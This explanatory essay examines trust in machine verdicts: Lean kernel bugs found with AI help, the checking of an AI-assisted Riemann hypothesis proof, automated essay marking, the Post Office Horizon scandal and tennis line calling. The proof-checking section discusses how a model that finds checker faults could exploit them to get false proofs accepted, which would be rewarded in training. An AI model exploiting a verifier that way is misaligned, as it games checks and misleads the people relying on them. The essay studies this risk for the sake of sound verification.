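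Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel had skipped a check on part of certain complicated type definitions. This was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and nobody writing ordinary proofs would have run into it by accident. Nanoda made that check but lacked a different one, a fault that had been public for about a week and was already fixed in the current version. Because of these two gaps, both checkers accepted Kumar's proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

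A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro copied that part of the design. A second checker therefore adds less protection if its programmer closely followed the design of the first.

Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, was harsher, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem reported several. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the model found. But according to Lean's release notes, both the kernel and nanoda accepted a bogus proof based on a later kernel fault, although the developers believe that lean4lean would not have.

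### Why so many faults appeared in one year

Paulson blames the size of Lean's kernel. HOL Light, which the Flyspeck team used for the Kepler conjecture, has a kernel with only a few basic rules. Everything else, such as lists and functions that call themselves, is built from those rules outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for these, which saves a lot of work but means more code has to be correct. For the four colour theorem, Gonthier used a proof assistant now called Rocq, which has had similar trouble. Paulson traces a number of its faults to how its kernel handles functions that call themselves.

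The design had not changed in 2026, but AI models were now helping to find bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for years people had found very few serious faults in its checkers. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and the number found in Lean and other proof assistants rose sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol helped Patrick Hulin find a fault in Lean's kernel. The developers' release notes (2026) record it as fixed on 22 July, three days before Kumar's "disproof". The security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find another fault, described in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts pieces out of text, but it still made Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked.

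A model that can find such faults could also use them to get a false proof accepted. The risk is greatest in training, where a developer who rewards every proof the kernel accepts would also reward an exploit. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is reassuring about current agents, but a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until somebody checked it with a better checker.

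Once programmers have repaired a kernel, they can quickly rerun it on everything the faulty version accepted. A newer checker can check all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. By contrast, people have to mark the answers again to find out which of a language-model judge's old verdicts were wrong.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum has no value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

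On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at 20 lines a minute for eight hours every day would take about five years. A four-page note came with it but did not contain the argument. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document.

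Andrew Sutherland at MIT rebuilt the proof the same day and put the logs online as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files compiled, and the final theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The table shows the first checkers' results. Con-leche is a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction.

| Checker | Written in | Result |
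|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all the files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one of the definitions in the proof. A checker should fail this way, whereas a language model will usually return a verdict even on an argument it can't follow.

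Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, the version that Trail of Bits had fooled, so a successful build alone would have been weak evidence. But nanoda is written in another language, and Sutherland built con-leche with a later version of Lean. Both checked the exported file, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks, again without errors. He links to the records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of other people rebuilt the proof and got the same exported file. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

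A much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, followed on 25 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the proof with Claude, and six checkers accepted it. People still had no complete version to read. Rubinstein's guide to the argument had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them. Confidence in the theorem came almost entirely from the checkers and from the people who had made sure that the checkers were checking the right statement.

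### Proving the right statement

A kernel can establish that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained the problem eight days before Alpöge's release in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, especially one written by AI:

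1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not one that merely resembles it?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard's example for the first question is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's formal version looks right and compiles, but it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and has no valid proof, so anyone trying to prove it would eventually notice. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept the proof.

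Answering the second question can require a very large computer, even though it sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not make any claims about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because an author can call any statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the whole numbers so that a familiar formula means something else. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that stated the Riemann hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The kernels and the list of axioms answer the fourth question.

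Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition that s is not 1 is there because of a problem with an early version. The zeta function becomes infinite at 1 and has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, and nobody had deliberately chosen what it should return at 1. Fukui reports that Buzzard and another mathematician, Ellenberg, noticed that the early statement depended on this accidental value. If it had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false even if Riemann was right.

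Loeffler and Stoll, who describe the work on Mathlib's statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), showed that the value is about −0.98, so the early version was harmless, but only by luck.

Sutherland found another way to test the meaning of the statement. Mathematicians have shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about whole numbers, and Sutherland used formal versions of these results to derive the inequalities from Alpöge's theorem. In Jeffrey Lagarias's version, the divisors of a positive whole number n never add up to more than H + eᴴ log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12 and the limit is about 12.8. Someone who doesn't trust the formal definition of the zeta function can read this inequality instead.

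Few theorems have statements that so many experts examined in advance. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To understand the theorem's statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which an AI system wrote. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked them all. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, but weak evidence against a mistake that would make it easier to prove than the intended one.

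Sometimes the formal statement is fine but is not the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar check of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

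A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If so, the Lean check is no evidence that the written argument is sound, though the theorem could still be true. The formal statement must also be the right one, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) lists this among the things that independent reviewers still had to check.

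Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because that result is about every possible text, it doesn't prevent people from agreeing on what one line about the zeta function means. Alpöge's proof didn't have to match a written argument, because none existed.

### Does trust only move somewhere else?

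Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who wrote the 1979 paper on social processes with Alan Perlis, think the events of 2026 proved them right. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that formal checking only hides the need for trust. Anyone who believes a Lean proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that turned it into a working program, and the operating system underneath. They cite a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, who showed that a compiler can insert a back door into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself, even when their source code shows no sign of it. Reading the kernel's source code would not reveal such a back door.

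They also warn that one false lemma in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. They describe the Collatz case as a sign of "shared architectural blind spots" between Lean and nanoda. But according to de Moura's more detailed account, the two programs had unrelated faults. The description does fit lean4lean.

Lean's developers had their own reason to strengthen the checking after the kernel faults of summer 2026. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), they now supply four extra checkers, so that Lean would accept a false result only if several unlikely faults occurred at once. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a formal proof of its consistency. Provided that set theory is consistent, the proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, but it does not rule out a compiler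 fault. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same procedure. The Lean and Rust compilers could both be faulty, but they are very unlikely to have the same fault. The same reasoning applies to hardware, because the processors at MIT and Waterloo would both have had to fail in ways that produced the same verdict.

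The two new checkers are not completely independent. They share a procedure, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so a kernel fault could in principle have let a mistake through. Claude was also involved at nearly every stage. It helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a serious weakness if people had to trust Claude to accept the result, but Bailey's nanoda does not depend on con-leche's proof, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported file and repeat the check.

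DeMillo and Lipton are right that no checker removes the need for trust. But less trust is needed when a false theorem has to get past several checkers written by different people, in different languages and on different machines. Using several checkers protects well against accidents, but less well against someone who studies them all and looks for a fault in each, as the Collatz "disproof" showed with two of them.

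Their objection about definitions is harder to answer, because extra checkers can't fix a wrong definition. They cite Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula applies to. A kernel would have accepted a proof for whichever definition they gave it.

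## What happened when machine verdicts were trusted outside mathematics?

Schools, courts and sports have all relied on machine verdicts, some of them for decades. A mathematician who doubts a proof checker can download the proof and run a different checker on it, but a student who doubts a program's mark, or a shopkeeper whose accounting system reports missing money, usually has no second checker.

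### Marking essays by counting words

Automated essay marking is the closest predecessor of today's AI judges. Education Week (1995) traces it to Ellis Page, who taught high-school English in the early 1950s and spent his weekends marking essays. Page started Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Its first trial used 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12, each marked by at least four teachers (Lamoreaux, *Robo-Grader*).

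No computer of the time could follow an argument, so Page looked for things it could count that tended to go with high marks, such as the length of the essay, the average length of its words and the number of commas. The program combined about 30 of these in a formula of this kind:

predicted mark = w₀ + w₁ × (number of words) + w₂ × (average word length) + w₃ × (number of commas) + …

The program chose the weights that best predicted teachers' average marks on essays they had already marked, then applied those weights to new essays. Page reported in 1966 that the predictions agreed with individual teachers about as well as the teachers agreed with each other.

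Page knew that commas don't make an essay good. He distinguished "rating simulation", which is meant only to reproduce the marks people give, from "master analysis", which would examine the writing itself. PEG did rating simulation, and by 1995, according to Education Week, it was more reliable than a handful of human judges.

In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner ran the best-known comparison with human markers, testing nine scoring systems on about 22,000 essays from American school tests. The best systems matched the final marks about as closely as two human markers matched each other. But the final mark usually combined two people's marks, which gave the programs the same unfair advantage that He and colleagues later measured in software engineering.

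By then the Educational Testing Service had a program that could mark 16,000 essays in 20 seconds, according to *Should computers grade student essays* (Ravitch, 2013). Les Perelman of MIT, one of the main critics, found that it rewarded long essays and long words and didn't penalise a student for writing that the War of 1812 began in 1945. Perelman also reanalysed the 2012 data and concluded that the systems gave far too much weight to length. In 2014 Perelman and a group of students wrote a program that generated grammatical but meaningless essays from up to three keywords. One commercial system gave the program's essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6.

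Programs could also give good writing low grades. The Japan Times' *Software program gives Gettysburg Address poor grade* (2013) describes a program that marked down Abraham Lincoln's speech, which is only about 270 words long.

Perelman's nonsense essays show that high agreement on ordinary essays had revealed very little about what the programs were measuring. This matters once students know how the marking works, because they can then write for the program. The nonsense essays don't show that the programs misjudged ordinary students, who were trying to make sense.

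### Language models as essay markers

No More Marking, a British assessment organisation, now uses language models to compare children's writing. A human or AI judge picks the better of two pieces, and the organisation turns many such choices into a score for each piece. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that in creative writing, two people choose the same piece about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. If each piece in a pair is equally likely to win, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.70 and about 0.65. The figures are comparable because both measure agreement with individual people, and they put the AI judges close to the human standard.

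Christodoulou and Wheadon, who run the organisation, distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable test gives the same result when repeated, while a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Their AI judges agree with each other more than people do, but Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that judges that measured only the length of an essay would too.

They offer three kinds of evidence for validity. The first is the agreement with human judges. The second is that AI scores rise as children get older, and a child's AI scores from different sessions correlate about as strongly as scores from human judges do. The third is that scores in one Australian project followed the expected curve, rising quickly at first and more slowly later.

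A program that only counted words might pass the second test and perhaps the third, because older children write more, and a child who wrote a long piece last term will probably write a long one this term. Agreement with people is better evidence, but it isn't decisive, because people are also swayed by length. Nagl cites research in which human graders gave higher marks to answers that were longer, had more legible handwriting or used more legal jargon. A more demanding test would use pairs in which experts agree the shorter piece is better.

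Agreement figures leave out some evidence in the AI judges' favour. Christodoulou reads the cases where people and the AI disagree most, and reports that most come from someone pressing the wrong button or struggling with bad handwriting. Christodoulou also tried to think of a way to get an undeserved top mark and couldn't. That is weaker evidence than submitting deliberately bad essays, as Perelman did, and the organisation lists systematic tests of this kind among its next steps.

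It also has yet to find out how teaching changes when teachers know that an AI is marking. If the AI rewarded long-windedness, teachers would eventually teach children to write that way, much as training against a flawed judge teaches a language model to exploit the flaw. For now people make 10% of the judgments, so two people see every piece of writing. These human judgments serve as a permanent calibration set and would reveal a sudden change in the AI's behaviour. They would be less useful for detecting a gradual change in which children learned to write in a way that impressed both human and AI judges.

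Regulators don't let such systems work alone in important exams. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, confirms in *Principles of AI use in marking* that its rules don't allow AI to be the only means of deciding a student's mark. Nagl explains that German law goes further. Candidates in exams that control entry to a profession are entitled to the essential reasons for a grade, and if they raise a substantiated objection, the examiners themselves must reconsider their assessment. An examiner who had adopted a program's mark would have no assessment of their own to reconsider.

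### Horizon and the computer that was always right

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office in Britain, calculated how much cash each branch should have. If the branch had less, the sub-postmaster, usually a self-employed shopkeeper, had to explain the shortfall or repay it. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and it took many sub-postmasters to court for theft, fraud and false accounting. The courts treated Horizon's figure as the correct answer and rarely questioned it.

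Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that this became harder as computer evidence grew more common. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose". The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had also wanted the section repealed, and that Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, with effect from 2000.

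At the time, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't, so prosecutors could present Horizon's figures without proving that Horizon was reliable. If the defendant produced evidence of a fault, the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was reliable. The defendant needed very little evidence in principle, but most had none because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records and the faults couldn't be seen from a shop counter.

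The Law Commission foresaw this problem. It asked how a defendant could produce evidence of a malfunction "without any knowledge of the working of the machine", but trusted the courts not to convict someone merely for failing to do so. Mason argues that the system did not work fairly, and that the presumption ignored the difference between hardware and software. Broken hardware often stops, but software with a bug can keep producing plausible figures.

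Burge argues for trusting a source until there is reason to doubt it, which sounds much like this presumption. That approach offers little protection when the people most motivated to look for reasons to doubt can't get the evidence.

Seema Misra ran a post office in Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults, but in 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

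Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on evidence from Horizon. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, compares this with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. Horizon could have been detecting thefts that paper accounts had missed or reporting shortfalls that didn't exist, and only evidence from outside Horizon could have shown which was true.

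Prosecutors should also have worried about the base rate of theft. If, say, one sub-postmaster in 500 steals, and the system wrongly reports a shortfall at just 1% of honest branches, most of the people it puts under suspicion will be innocent.

In December 2019, High Court judge Peter Fraser found in a civil case brought by sub-postmasters that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single Act in 2024.

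Keeping section 69 might not have prevented all this. Courts had made its test easy to pass, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working. A Post Office witness might have given similar assurances about Horizon. But the prosecution would at least have had to make that claim and defend it under questioning.

### Reform of the rule

In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice acknowledged that Horizon had exposed the limits of the presumption and asked for views on changing it. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a project on AI in criminal justice, replied that both section 69 and the presumption were out of date for AI systems.

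On 10 March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). This would have avoided the main practical objection to section 69, that prosecutors had to prove every phone and till was working even when nobody disputed it.

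Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, read out comparisons that the minister had supplied. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice had not ground to a halt in either country. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Keen, for the opposition, said there was a clear need to remove the presumption and complained that the government's call for evidence had closed almost a year earlier. The government preferred to change the rules of court procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

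The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was much narrower than Chakrabarti's amendment and aimed to make prosecutors comply with existing conditions for hearsay and computer records. One of the sections it concerned expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set.

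The next amendments to the rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), were made on 29 June and did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore remained in place after both attempts at reform.

### Line calls in tennis

Electronic line calling is a much narrower task. Cameras follow the ball, and a program calculates where it landed and whether it touched the line. Where the ball landed is a physical fact that engineers can measure in other ways, so they can test the system without relying on people's opinions.

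The makers of Hawk-Eye, the best-known system, long said its average error was 3.6 millimetres. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected in 2008 that an average doesn't show how large the biggest errors are, and that television graphics made the result look exact. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, the system called a Rafael Nadal shot in by one millimetre. If the errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.6 millimetres, a ball measured as one millimetre in is actually out about 41% of the time, compared with about 1% for a ball measured as ten millimetres in. The closest calls, which players most want settled, are therefore the least certain, but there are few of them, and errors are about equally likely to favour either player.

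From 2007 to 2024, line judges made the calls at Wimbledon, and players could challenge them and have an electronic system decide, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). In 2025 the tournament replaced the line judges with automatic calls from more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, RNZ (2025) reports. The men's tour and the Australian and US Opens had already switched, while the French Open kept its line judges, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025).

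Since the change, players can't challenge an automatic call, and the umpire doesn't use video replays. If the system fails to make a call, the umpire makes it. If the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in, the players replay the point.

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal on Centre Court when Kartal hit the ball long, but no out call came. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play, made a phone call and ordered a replay. Kartal won the point and then the game. "They stole the game from me," Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth. She later won the match.

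The organisers first said an operator had switched the system off for that point. They later found that it had been off on part of one side of the court for the whole game and had missed three calls, as BBC's *'Human error'* describes. Helwerth had called two of the three without knowing anything was wrong. The organisers blamed human error and said they still had full confidence in the tracking's accuracy.

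They may well have been right about the tracking's accuracy, but it didn't matter while the system was off. This failure was hard to notice because the system announces only balls that are out, so when it is off, it looks exactly as if it has judged every ball in. Players care about such failures as well as measurement error, but a published error in millimetres covers only the latter.

### Who can find the mistake, and who pays for it

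| | Measured error | How someone can contest a verdict | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No More Marking's AI judges | Disagree with a person on 17–18% of pairs, compared with 15% between people | Two people also see every piece of writing | Pupils, and later their teaching |
| Horizon | Prosecutors did not have to give one | The defendant had to find evidence of a fault | Sub-postmasters, through debt, convictions and prison |
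| Line calling | An average of 3.6 mm for Hawk-Eye | Only when the system fails to make a call | One player, usually by a single point |

Horizon was the worst of the three in every column, and each weakness made the others more harmful. Juries had no measured error rate to tell them how much a shortfall proved, and defendants couldn't supply that evidence because they had no access to the system. The Post Office could have investigated but had little reason to, because sub-postmasters were paying for the shortfalls.

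Tennis gives players almost no right of appeal, yet automatic calling has done little harm. Its errors are small, neither player chose the system to gain an advantage, and thousands of spectators can see when a ball lands well out. People noticed the Wimbledon failure within minutes, while sub-postmasters waited about twenty years for the High Court's findings on Horizon. Essay marking falls between these two cases. A pupil can reread the essay and argue that the mark is wrong, but a slightly wrong mark is hard to notice, and so is a small bias across thousands of pupils.

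Appealing also depends on being able to afford it. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position on Horizon. By March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal to reach court over Capture, an earlier accounting program. The sub-postmaster in that case had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.
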